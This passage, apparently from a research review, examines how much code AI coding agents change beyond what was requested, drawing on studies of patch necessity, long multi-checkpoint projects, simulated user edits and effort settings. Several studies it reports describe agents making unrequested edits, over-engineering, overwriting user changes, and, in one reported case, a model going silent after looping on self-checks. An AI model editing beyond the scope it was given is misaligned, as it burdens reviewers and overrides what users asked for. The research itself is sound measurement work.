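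Reasoning could also make edits smaller, because a model that knows which line is wrong has less need to rewrite the whole function. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that models fixing bugs used more of their reasoning to locate the fault and plan the repair than they did when writing new code. But the study measured only correctness and token use, so it doesn't show whether this made their edits smaller.

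### From single functions to coding agents

Studies that compare edits with a known minimal fix mostly use single functions, as Goel and colleagues point out. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the model has to return the whole function, so rewriting it takes little more work than copying it. A coding agent can often replace one passage without touching the rest of the file. However, Chai and colleagues found that precision fell as programs got longer, so a large file may offer more opportunities to over-edit.

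The wording of the request may also have encouraged additions. It ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." A model could reasonably take "complete" to mean that something was missing and add input checks. A developer who wrote only "fix this bug" might get a smaller edit.

Planted bugs may also differ from the ones developers make by accident. Chai and colleagues asked experienced Python programmers to tell the study's planted bugs from natural ones, and the programmers were right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. But the supposedly natural bugs came from DebugBench, which the same paper describes as a synthetic benchmark, so the test doesn't show much about real bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on real Java bugs. Before training to reduce over-editing, the models had an average excess of about 0.11, but they fixed only 7% and 15% of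 the bugs.

Another limitation is that the true fix isn't always the only good one. When Zhu and colleagues audited 100 working repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and four were unclear. Most high excess scores therefore reflect over-editing, though only one person did the audit. In a few of the repairs that Chai and colleagues inspected, the extra edit fixed a real bug in the supposedly correct program. Planted-bug tests count such edits as unnecessary, so they can't measure the benefit of looking beyond the request, which FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to reward.

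Most of these tests also give the model one attempt and no tools. In a partial exception, Chai and colleagues let models revise failed repairs up to three times on a set of 500 programs, in some cases after seeing the tests and error messages. More repairs worked, but precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code was the most precise of the setups that showed the model the tests and error messages, at only about 50%. The extra work in this experiment came from repeated attempts, not a higher effort setting.

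*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) did vary the effort setting of an agent. It analysed Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks, with two runs of each task at each of four levels. These are the averages per run at the lowest and highest of those levels:

| | low | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Reading and exploring | 14.4 | 27.1 |
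| File edits | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

The agent edited files about 1.5 times as often at xhigh, which gave it more opportunities to over-edit. But it was also five times as likely to review its changes at the end, when it could still remove unnecessary ones. The number of edits doesn't show which effect was stronger, because one edit can change a character or a whole file, and the analysis didn't test whether the edits were needed. A more direct test would be to plant one-line bugs in a repository and run the same agent on them at every effort level.

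## How much of an agent's patch to a real repository is unneeded?

Real bugs don't come with a known smallest fix, so Goel and colleagues at Microsoft split patches into pieces and tested which ones could be removed. Their November 2026 study covers 7,660 successful runs by 18 models.

In a study on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, slightly less than in developers' own patches. Agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. Whether agents over-edit less than developers depends on how one decides which code is needed. The study didn't vary the effort setting, so it can't show whether higher effort makes over-editing worse.

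### Tracing and removing each block

Goel and colleagues start with the log of a run, which records every tool call. They reapply the agent's edits, in order, to the project as it was before the run, noting which step last wrote each line. They keep the run only if the result matches the submitted patch exactly, which happened for 97% of runs on SWE-bench Verified.

They then split the patch into blocks. Two changes with at most one unchanged line between them form a single block, and a new file also counts as one block. The researchers label each block as code, test, documentation or another type, and link it to the step that wrote it. After removing each block in turn and rerunning the hidden tests, they calculate the patch's necessity precision:

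necessity precision = needed blocks ÷ all blocks

In the `parse_date("")` example, only one of the four blocks is needed, so the necessity precision is 1/4. The log of the run shows that the agent added the type guard and the debugging message while investigating the error, and renamed the variable while tidying up after the fix.

Even a careful patch can score below 1 because tests have gaps. The researchers therefore grade the developers' patches the same way, as a baseline for the agents.

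Of the 7,660 runs, 6,728 are on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. All used Copilot CLI, a command-line harness from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

### Why agents' patches are longer

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. This comparison is unfair to the agents because it counts the tests they wrote but not the tests the developers wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) splits each developer's change into the test files, which become the hidden tests, and the rest, which becomes the reference solution. It uses only changes that included tests, so every reference solution is missing some of its developer's work.

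The ratio falls as the comparison gets closer to like for like:

| Lines counted | Median model, relative to developers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 | 0.94–5.10 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 | 0.79–2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72–1.36 |

Of the blocks that Goel and colleagues could remove without failing the hidden tests, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments and formatting. Nearly every test block counts as unneeded because the grader resets the test files, so a score that included tests would mostly measure how many tests a model writes. GPT-6.1 Sol edited tests in all 377 of its patches and scored 0.27 over all blocks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited them in 45 of 367 and scored 0.85. The study's main results therefore count only code blocks.

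*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared patch sizes alone and concluded that overlong patches are widespread. It covered 28 systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, looking at the tasks each system had solved. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. Its patches also raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, by 44% more than the developers' patches did.

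Tests and leftover scripts explain the most extreme results. Four systems changed, on average, more than 11 times as many lines as the developers, and these four also left such files in their patches most often. But the median system left them in only seven patches. One system, Trae, left none and still changed an average of 98% more lines than the developers.

Part of the remaining difference arises because Luo and colleagues average the ratios from each task, which gives tasks with tiny developer patches a large influence. Suppose the developers changed 2 lines in one task and 100 in another, and an agent changed 8 and 80. The agent's ratios are 4 and 0.8, which average 2.4, so its patches are 140% larger on average. But it changed 88 lines in total against the developers' 102, which is 14% fewer. The code-only figure of 0.86 comes from totals like these. The leaderboard systems also used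 different models, all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write more concise code.

Two groups appear to have analysed the same 333 patches, which the open-source harness SWE-agent produced with Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and colleagues measured these patches at almost eight times the size of the developers' on average. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removed edits from the patches for as long as the agent's own tests kept passing. This removed only 20% of the changed lines in files that had existed before the run. Of the 327 patches that still passed the hidden tests afterwards, 237 hadn't shrunk at all. Including new files raised the share of removable lines to 63.5%, mostly because of leftover scripts and build files.

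So a patch can be much longer than the developer's and still contain little that anyone can simply delete. Sometimes the agent has found a valid but longer solution. It may also have written 30 interdependent lines where three would do. Comparing the sizes of the two patches can reveal that kind of excess, but removing blocks of code can't.

A small patch doesn't necessarily mean the agent was disciplined, either. When Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2 in 2023, its patches averaged 20 lines, including unchanged context, against 44 for the developers' patches on the same tasks, but it resolved under 5% of the tasks.

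### How much of the code is unneeded

Agents' code had an average necessity precision of 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored clearly above developers on the tasks the models solved. Three Gemini Flash models scored clearly below (0.765 to 0.791), and the other four did not clearly differ from developers. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.898, about 0.03 above developers on the same tasks, so it showed no sign of unusual over-editing in these runs.

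The 11% figure is an average over patches, so it understates how much of a typical long patch is unneeded. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's contain only one code block. These patches score 1 by definition, because removing the only block removes the fix. When all the blocks are pooled, 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' are unneeded. The unneeded share of a patch with many blocks is likely to be closer to these pooled figures.

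Models that solve the same number of tasks can write very different amounts of unneeded code. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each resolved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, necessity precision had almost no relation to resolve rate, so a model's place on the leaderboard is a poor predictor of how much unneeded code it writes.

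The ranking doesn't match the planted-bug results either, where GPT models made larger edits than Claude models. Here GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score, 0.946. The models, tasks and harness were different, so both results can be right.

The harness seems to matter less than the model. Goel and colleagues compared final patches from Copilot CLI with patches by the same models in other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on tasks that both had solved. The averages differed by less than two points.

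Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable without the developer baseline. On SWE-bench Pro, developers scored about 0.49 because the hidden tests run less than half of their code. The two models tested there scored about 0.6, which was better than the developers but would look poor on SWE-bench Verified.

### What counts as needed

In software research, an oracle is the check that decides whether a version of the code is acceptable. Hidden tests are a convenient but incomplete oracle. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. They used a language model to write extra tests that would pass on one version and fail on the other, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' versions.

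Goel and colleagues adapted this idea to single blocks, using scripts that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote without seeing the hidden tests or the developer's patch. The 89% of blocks that changed the program's behaviour fall into three groups, according to which behaviour the developer had chosen:

| Result for 3,559 agents' blocks that looked unneeded | Share |
|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35% |
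| The developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 45% |
| Mixed results, or a match with neither | 8% |
| The scripts find no difference | 11% |

The blocks in the second row come closest to unrequested changes in behaviour, because the agent changed something that the developer left alone.

The researchers used these results to build a strengthened oracle. It counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it, or if the developer's version behaves like the patch that includes it. A third, more lenient oracle counts any block that changes behaviour. The three treat untested blocks in a date parser as follows:

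| Untested block | Tests only | Strengthened oracle | Any change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and developer both correct a second parser | unneeded | needed | needed |
| Only the agent adds a guard | unneeded | unneeded | needed |
| Only the developer adds a guard | unneeded | needed | needed |
| Either one renames a variable | unneeded | unneeded | unneeded |

Agents score higher than developers with tests only (0.887 against 0.864), but lower with the strengthened oracle (0.925 against 0.970). They score slightly higher again if any change in behaviour counts (0.978 against 0.970).

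The reversal happens because the strengthened oracle uses the developer's patch as its reference, so a block from that patch always matches it. Of the developers' 432 probed blocks, 363 changed behaviour, and the oracle classed all 363 as needed. An agent's block that changes behaviour is classed as needed only if the developer happened to choose the same behaviour. For example, an untested guard in a bug fix counts as needed if the developer added it, but not if only the agent did.

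This makes the 4.5-point gap weak evidence that agents over-edit more than people. Developers' patches also aren't a reliable record of what maintainers want, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A patch that differs from the developer's isn't always wrong, either. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' versions and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect.

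The agents' lead over developers under the test-only oracle is no more reliable, because that oracle counts untested parts of the developers' fixes as unneeded. But agents leave unneeded code by either standard. Even with the strengthened oracle, about 18% of all the agents' code blocks were unneeded, and most of the unneeded blocks that the researchers could probe changed what the program does.

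### Which steps write the unneeded code

Unneeded edits may be left over from debugging, when an agent tries an idea, finds that it was wrong and doesn't undo the edit. Goel and colleagues suspected this, and stated before the main experiments that a debugging share of at least 40% would confirm it.

On SWE-bench Verified, 4% of the unneeded code blocks (154 of 3,987) came from debugging, meaning steps that explored the code, reproduced the bug or tested a hypothesis. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised an existing fix produced another 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the purpose of each step that had written a surviving block. If test files count too, the debugging share rises to 26%, because agents often write a test to reproduce the bug and then keep it.

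The `parse_date` example is therefore unusual, because agents write most unneeded code as part of the fix itself. Much of it was already in the patch when the agent's own tests first passed. If this is also true at higher effort, extra rounds of debugging shouldn't add much unneeded code, but a higher setting could still lead the agent to write a more elaborate initial fix.

Mathai and colleagues instead attribute unneeded changes to the agent's search for a solution, which leaves abandoned attempts in the patch. In one of their examples, SWE-agent repaired a memory leak in the Linux kernel after three rounds of editing and testing. The patch changed 21 lines, but only three were needed, and those three were identical to the human fix. Across four harnesses, the researchers could remove 18% to 33% of the changed lines in patches for kernel bugs.

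The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If an agent writes what it believes is the fix, sees the tests fail and adds something else, Goel and colleagues would probably label the first edit as part of the fix, while Mathai and colleagues would call it left over from the search. The results from Mathai and colleagues also suggest that unneeded edits come both from the search and from padding in the fix itself. Removing whole rounds, meaning everything the agent wrote between two test runs, accounted for roughly a third to two thirds of the reduction, depending on the harness. The rest came from rounds that also contained needed edits, as one would expect if agents pad the fix while writing it.

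### Larger tasks

DeepSWE tasks require new features, and the patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified. Agents' code scored 0.797 on DeepSWE, close to the reference solutions' 0.785. But code made up 58% of the unneeded blocks, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified, so a reviewer can't dismiss most of the excess as extra tests.

On this benchmark, models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision is −0.59, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. These are the scores for seven of the 17 models:

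| Model | DeepSWE tasks resolved | Necessity precision of code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.1% | 0.767 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.4% | 0.822 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 0.808 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.2% | 0.840 |

Stronger models solve harder tasks, which might need longer patches with more room for excess. This explains at most part of the correlation, which is still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compare each model only with others that solved the same tasks. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Kimi K3 and Opus 5 solved nearly as many tasks as the top models and left less unneeded code than most models did on the same tasks.

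Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patch size. The 12 best systems in their sample changed 223% more lines than developers on average, and the 12 worst changed 118% more. Systems that revise their patches repeatedly changed 406% more, compared with 96% more for those that don't. These systems differ in many other ways, and the line counts include leftover scripts, so the figures don't establish that more work produces more excess.

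### The missing effort setting

Goel and colleagues don't report which effort settings they used or compare different levels. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot CLI offers configurable reasoning levels, and recommended the default for everyday tasks.

If the researchers kept the defaults, the models may have run at different effort levels, which could explain some of the gaps between them. The correlation on DeepSWE has the same weakness. It compares different models, so it can't show whether any of them would leave more unneeded code at xhigh than at low.

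Opus 5's good result also doesn't conflict with its lower FrontierCode score at higher effort. Anthropic reported that drop only at effort settings above high, and Opus 5 may have run at medium or high in Copilot CLI.

### What removing blocks can't detect

The best-known example of over-editing could get a perfect score for necessity precision. If the 34 lines that Opus 5 rewrote at xhigh effort were next to its one-character fix, they would form one block with it. Removing that block would make the tests fail, so the whole rewrite would count as needed. Comparing the changed lines would reveal the over-editing, which is a good reason to report code size as well.

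Testing one block at a time can also mislead. If an agent adds the same check in two places and either one is enough to pass the tests, each looks unneeded, although removing both would break the fix. This seems to be rare, because 99.8% of the patches still passed when the researchers removed all the blocks marked as unneeded by the strengthened oracle at once.

The study includes only patches that resolved the task, so it excludes those where an agent fixed the bug and then broke something with an unrequested edit. Chai and colleagues saw this happen with planted bugs, so the figures may leave out some of the most harmful cases. SWE-bench Verified is an old public benchmark, and models that saw the developers' fixes in training might imitate the size of those fixes.

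The largest gap is the lack of human judgment. As a substitute, Goel and colleagues checked whether a block lay outside every function the developer had edited, which suggests that the developer wouldn't have written it. Given one block outside those functions and one inside, the removal test picks the outside one about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Block size does so 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. But fewer than half of the blocks the test flags are outside those functions, and a reviewer might want to keep some of the flagged blocks.

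The researchers have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or over-edited. Two language models have labelled them and agreed on 72, but no person has labelled any yet.

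## Do unrequested edits build up over long tasks?

An agent that works for hours has more chances to make unrequested edits than one that repairs a single line, and its patch is harder to check. Agents' code tends to become more repetitive and complex as they extend it. But researchers have measured the code's bulk and complexity, not unrequested edits, and some of the bulk comes from agents changing existing code too little.

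### Why length could matter

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unrequested edit at each step, the chance that it makes at least one in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On CursorBench, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 32 steps per task at low effort and 144 at max. At those step counts, the chance would rise from about 28% to 76%.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that one unrequested edit makes another no more or less likely. Real runs probably don't work like that. Suppose only one task in ten contains anything the agent would tidy up, and the risk on those tasks is 10% per step. The average risk across all tasks is still 1% per step, but the chance of at least one unrequested edit is about 10% whether the run takes 32 steps or 144. The average number of unrequested edits per task still rises from 0.3 to 1.4, but they all occur in that tenth of tasks.

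Many of the additional steps may also be harmless. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 23 more actions per run at xhigh effort than at low, but only about three more file edits (8.3 instead of 5.4). If each edit has a 5% chance of being unrequested, the chance of at least one unrequested edit rises from about 24% to 35%, a much smaller increase.

Independence could also fail because later work builds on earlier extras. If an agent adds a cache that nobody wanted, it may later test the cache, document it and route new features through it. Removing the cache would then break features the developer requested, so the cache would count as needed under Goel and colleagues' removal test.

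Long tasks also produce large patches, which are hard to review closely. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) reports that reference solutions changed an average of 13 lines for its SWE-bench Verified tasks and 730 for its DeepSWE tasks. A reviewer would easily notice ten unrequested lines alongside a 13-line fix, but could miss them among 730.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints, it has to extend the tool to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, fix matches automatically, and handle three more languages.

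The agent starts with an empty folder. At each checkpoint it gets the new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses how to organise the code. It never sees the tests.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in a few functions. They give every function a mass, based on its number of lines and its cyclomatic complexity:

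mass = complexity × √lines

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 4, 5 and 12 and lengths of 16, 25 and 100 lines. Their masses are 16, 25 and 120, so erosion is 120/161, or about 0.75. The agent must then add 36 lines containing seven decisions. Erosion rises to about 0.84 if it adds them to the largest function, but falls to about 0.57 if it puts them in a new one.

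Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. One such pattern is rebuilding a list item by item when a built-in function would do.

None of the 15 models passed every test for any whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Counting only the new tests, it passed at 28.1% of checkpoints, but in about half of those cases the program still failed an earlier requirement.

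Between the first and last checkpoints, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with hand-written code that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

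Some growth in complexity is normal, because the programs have to do more at every checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues therefore applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

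Verbosity also grew almost seven times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as it did between sampled commits in the human repositories, and erosion grew five times as fast. These rates are harder to interpret than the averages because each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits spread across the history of a project that may be far larger. Verbosity and erosion are both ratios, which change more easily in a small program.

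The prompt may also have discouraged agents from cleaning up. It told them to write a program that fully meets the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." A different prompt, which listed bad habits to avoid, lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But with that prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints. Across the models the researchers tried, such prompts improved the code from the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse.

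### Too much code from too few edits

A rise in erosion or verbosity doesn't mean an agent is making more unrequested edits. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes an example from an earlier version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 was building a tool that evaluates digital circuits, and had written a 65-line function to read values such as 0 and 1. The next checkpoint required a third value, X, for "unknown". The agent copied the function, changed the copy to accept X, and kept both versions. It left them untouched for four more checkpoints while adding over 4,500 lines elsewhere. Orlanski estimates that a single function with an extra option would have saved more than 60 lines.

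In that case the agent changed too little of the existing code. Merging the two functions would have meant editing code that already worked and wasn't mentioned in the new specification. A strict limit on scope, like some of those in FrontierCode, could penalise the merge but allow the copy. An agent that learned to leave surrounding code alone might therefore do better on FrontierCode while accumulating duplicate code in long projects.

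Copying of this kind accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns, which were present from the start, grew by only 0.3%. This is some evidence against the idea that padding gets steadily worse in a long project, but the patterns cover coding style and don't measure whether agents added features that nobody requested.

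Duplication isn't always a mistake either. Hugging Face's widely used *transformers* library is one of the most verbose human-written repositories, scoring 0.45, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Training a model to avoid duplication can also lead it to add other unnecessary code. Orlanski found that GPT-5.4 produced fewer duplicated lines than GPT-5.3, but that trivial wrappers, functions that do little except call another function, increased from three to seven.

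### Newer models and higher effort

The main SlopCodeBench study can't show how effort affects long projects, because nearly every run used high effort. For models running in Claude Code, "high" was a thinking budget, not an effort level.

The company Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes later results. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists three newer models at both medium and xhigh effort, though it doesn't state who ran them or how many times. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for medium effort and the second for xhigh:

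| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Duplicated lines | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 8.5% → 2.2% | 14.3% → 12.8% | $0.99 → $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.16 | 1.2% → 1.9% | 14.8% → 16.3% | $1.33 → $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 2.5% → 20.3% | 15.3% → 13.3% | $1.25 → $2.64 |

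All three models wrote less eroded and less verbose code at xhigh, possibly because the agents used the extra effort to reorganise their code. That kind of refactoring lowered Opus 5's score on FrontierCode, but it could be worth doing in a project that the agent will have to extend again.

This comparison of medium and xhigh effort is too weak to rely on. The leaderboard includes runs with different prompts but doesn't show which prompt each run used. Its three entries for GPT-5.4 at high effort have the same erosion and verbosity scores as the three prompts in the original study. If the newer models' medium and xhigh runs also used different prompts, the prompt could explain the whole difference. The two GPT-6 Astra runs also used different versions of Codex. The number of checkpoints passed changed by only three or four out of 196, which is too few to show whether xhigh helped or hurt.

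Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) summarises a smaller test that the X user dexhorthy published in August. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all the tests at 10 of 30 checkpoints, and Kimi K3 passed at seven or eight, depending on which company hosted it. Each configuration had one run, at an unstated effort level. Growth in a long project can be useful; GPT-5.6 Sol's project, for example, included 1,318 lines of test code. The figures suggest that newer models also struggle with such tasks, but they add little else because Tabbit couldn't recheck the original post.

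### When a user changes the code during the run

The user may also make edits during a long session. Tan and colleagues found changes attributed to the user in 59% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. An agent that overwrites such a change without good reason has made an unrequested edit, though it may build on a mistake if it accepts every change.

SWE-Touch tests the second problem. For each task, a separate model writes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the correct fix. When the agent reads or changes the relevant code, the benchmark applies the edit and sends a message from a simulated user, which it can do up to three times. The tests fail if the edit stays in place, even with the reference solution applied, so the agent has to correct or remove it.

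Across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these edits lowered the average resolve rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Tan and colleagues then examined runs that failed on tasks the model had solved without interference, and found that the user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63% of them. Opus 4.8 left the conflict in place in only 17% of its failures, and more often replaced the user's code with a wrong fix of its own (38%).

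The average resolve rate of seven models fell by 7.2 points when the simulated user made a conflicting edit, but by only 0.1 points when the edit was harmless, so interruptions alone don't explain the drop. Obedience to the user's message doesn't fully explain it either. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the conflicting edit appeared without a message, and none when it got only the message.

So some agents tend to keep the code they find, even when it stops them from finishing the task. If they treated their own unrequested edits the same way, those edits would stay in the code and later work would depend on them. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, and an agent may be more willing to undo its own work than a user's.

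The study also provides little evidence about whether agents leave changes alone when they should, because overwriting the user's edit is the correct response in its main test. The results for harmless edits show that agents still solved the tasks, but not whether they kept the edits. In practice, a developer who makes a conflicting change may have changed their mind about the task, and asking would often be the best response. The grader only runs tests, so an agent gets no credit for asking.

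Longer tasks didn't clearly make the problem worse. The average loss was about 5 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3 on DeepSWE, both smaller than on SWE-bench Verified. However, several models solved almost nothing on DeepSWE even without interference, so their scores could barely fall. Opus 4.8's score didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro but fell 10 points on DeepSWE, a difference of only five of 50 attempts (25 tasks, each run twice). The edits also arrived at fixed times on the longer tasks instead of when the agent reached the relevant code.

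### Claude Opus 5 in a 24-hour research task

Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that two habits make the model less useful for long, open-ended research. One is "poor calibration of task scope". Opus 5 is good at finding edge cases in existing code, but tends to over-engineer and to put too much weight on marginal changes that don't improve the code overall. The other is unproductive checking. In several cases, the model spent hours debugging an elaborate system for verifying results before it had any, and then ran out of time.

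In Anthropic's detailed example, a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger at this kind of work, delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, once at high effort and once at max. One run stopped trying to avoid GDF-11 and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours.

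This shows that unrequested work can ruin a long run by using up time needed for the task, even if the patch contains no unwanted edits. But Anthropic attributes the two failures to loops of self-checking, not to extra edits. It makes a separate observation about scope in code, and gives no figures for how often that problem occurs.

The example can't show whether effort made things worse, either. Anthropic doesn't say which run used which effort level, both runs failed, and there was no run at low or medium effort for comparison. Anthropic also cites the example as evidence that Opus 5 would be less helpful than Mythos 5 for developing new biological weapons, so a weakness in long research tasks supported the lower risk rating Anthropic gave Opus 5.

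### Does extra code cause later failures?

A higher effort setting would harm long projects through over-editing only if it led the agent to make more unrequested edits, those edits built up, and the buildup made later work fail.

Researchers have tested how effort affects edits mainly in short tasks. Anthropic's experiment with a scope instruction supports an effect for Opus 5, while the planted-bug studies found that reasoning enlarged some models' edits and shrank others'. The only evidence from long projects is Snorkel AI's comparison, which measures the structure of the code but not whether anyone wanted it.

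There is better evidence that complexity and duplication build up, but nobody has counted unrequested edits at each stage of a long project. Goel and colleagues found that code made up a larger share of the unneeded material on DeepSWE's larger tasks. However, they examined only finished patches, so their results don't show whether the agents added unneeded material faster as they worked.

The effect on later work is the least certain. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the state of the code at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.02). The number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation with it (−0.21) and predicted the next checkpoint's cost fairly well (0.50). These correlations may not reflect harm from extra code, since programs also get longer at later checkpoints, which have more requirements.

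A direct test would be to stop an agent halfway through a long task, make two copies of the project and remove the unneeded edits from one. The same agent would then finish the task several times from each copy. If it did better from the cleaned copy, those edits were causing some of the later failures.

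## What reduces unrequested edits without losing correct fixes?

An agent's extra code is worth reducing even if it causes no later failures, because someone has to review it. The easiest remedy is to ask the agent to preserve existing code. On single functions, this makes edits smaller and slightly raises the share of correct repairs, and it seems to help Claude Opus 5 in real repositories too. Training has had the same effect on small models. Automatically cleaning up a finished patch is riskier, because tests can't identify all the code that a fix needs.

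### Asking for a smaller edit

For narrow tasks, Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 suggests instructing the model to settle minor questions itself and ask the user only if the request could mean substantially different tasks. If Opus 5 sees a better approach, it should "say so in a sentence and continue with the task as asked". The instruction also tells it to finish the whole task, which guards against doing too little. Anthropic gives no figures for how much this wording changes the model's patches.

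Zhu and colleagues tested a much shorter instruction, adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their request to fix a function. The average excess edit fell in all 50 model settings, and from 0.195 to 0.131 overall. In a 100-token function, that is like adding about 15 unnecessary tokens instead of 25. Added cognitive complexity fell by 27%, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The improvement remained when they reworded the instruction.

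Other models have responded less predictably. When Ke and colleagues asked two older models to make minimal changes to broken Verilog programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of correct repairs rose from 57% to 68%, but GPT-4's fell from 70% to 56%. Even so, both models produced more repairs that were correct and no larger than the true fix.

In *PAFT*, asking for "the minimal change" raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate on real Java bugs from 5.8% to 8.3%. The average edit grew from 143 to 149 characters. That average covers only the bugs the model fixed, so the increase may come from newly fixed bugs that needed longer edits.

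### Why the repository results look different

Luo and colleagues concluded that minimality instructions barely affect patch size in real repositories. Among their 28 systems, those with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than developers did, compared with 191% for those without one. Systems whose prompts only implied that patches should be small changed 50% more.

This doesn't contradict the single-function results, because Luo and colleagues compared systems with different models and harnesses, not one system with and without the instruction. Some teams may have added the instruction because their agent was writing bulky patches. The researchers describe the result as an association. Their line counts also include tests and leftover scripts, so an agent could follow the instruction when editing source code and still submit a long patch.

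A general request for minimal edits may also work less well in a repository. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the model sees one short function and has to change one or two lines. A coding agent has to work out which files the task covers, and it can't learn that from "keep the patch small". More specific guidance may help. In Eun and colleagues' pilot, a guide to which files the agent could, should and shouldn't edit reduced both extra edits and missed ones.

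Program length may also matter. The models in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had instructions to edit minimally, but their precision still fell as programs got longer.

The best test on repositories is Anthropic's own experiment with FrontierCode, where a brief scope instruction restored Opus 5's performance on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic kept the model the same, unlike Luo and colleagues in their comparison. Goel and colleagues planned to test preservation instructions on repository tasks but didn't run that experiment.

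### Lowering the effort setting

Anthropic recommends low and medium effort on Opus 5 wherever quality doesn't drop, and xhigh for demanding coding. It says Opus 5's code reviews stay accurate at lower effort, but doesn't say how much less thorough the model becomes when it changes code.

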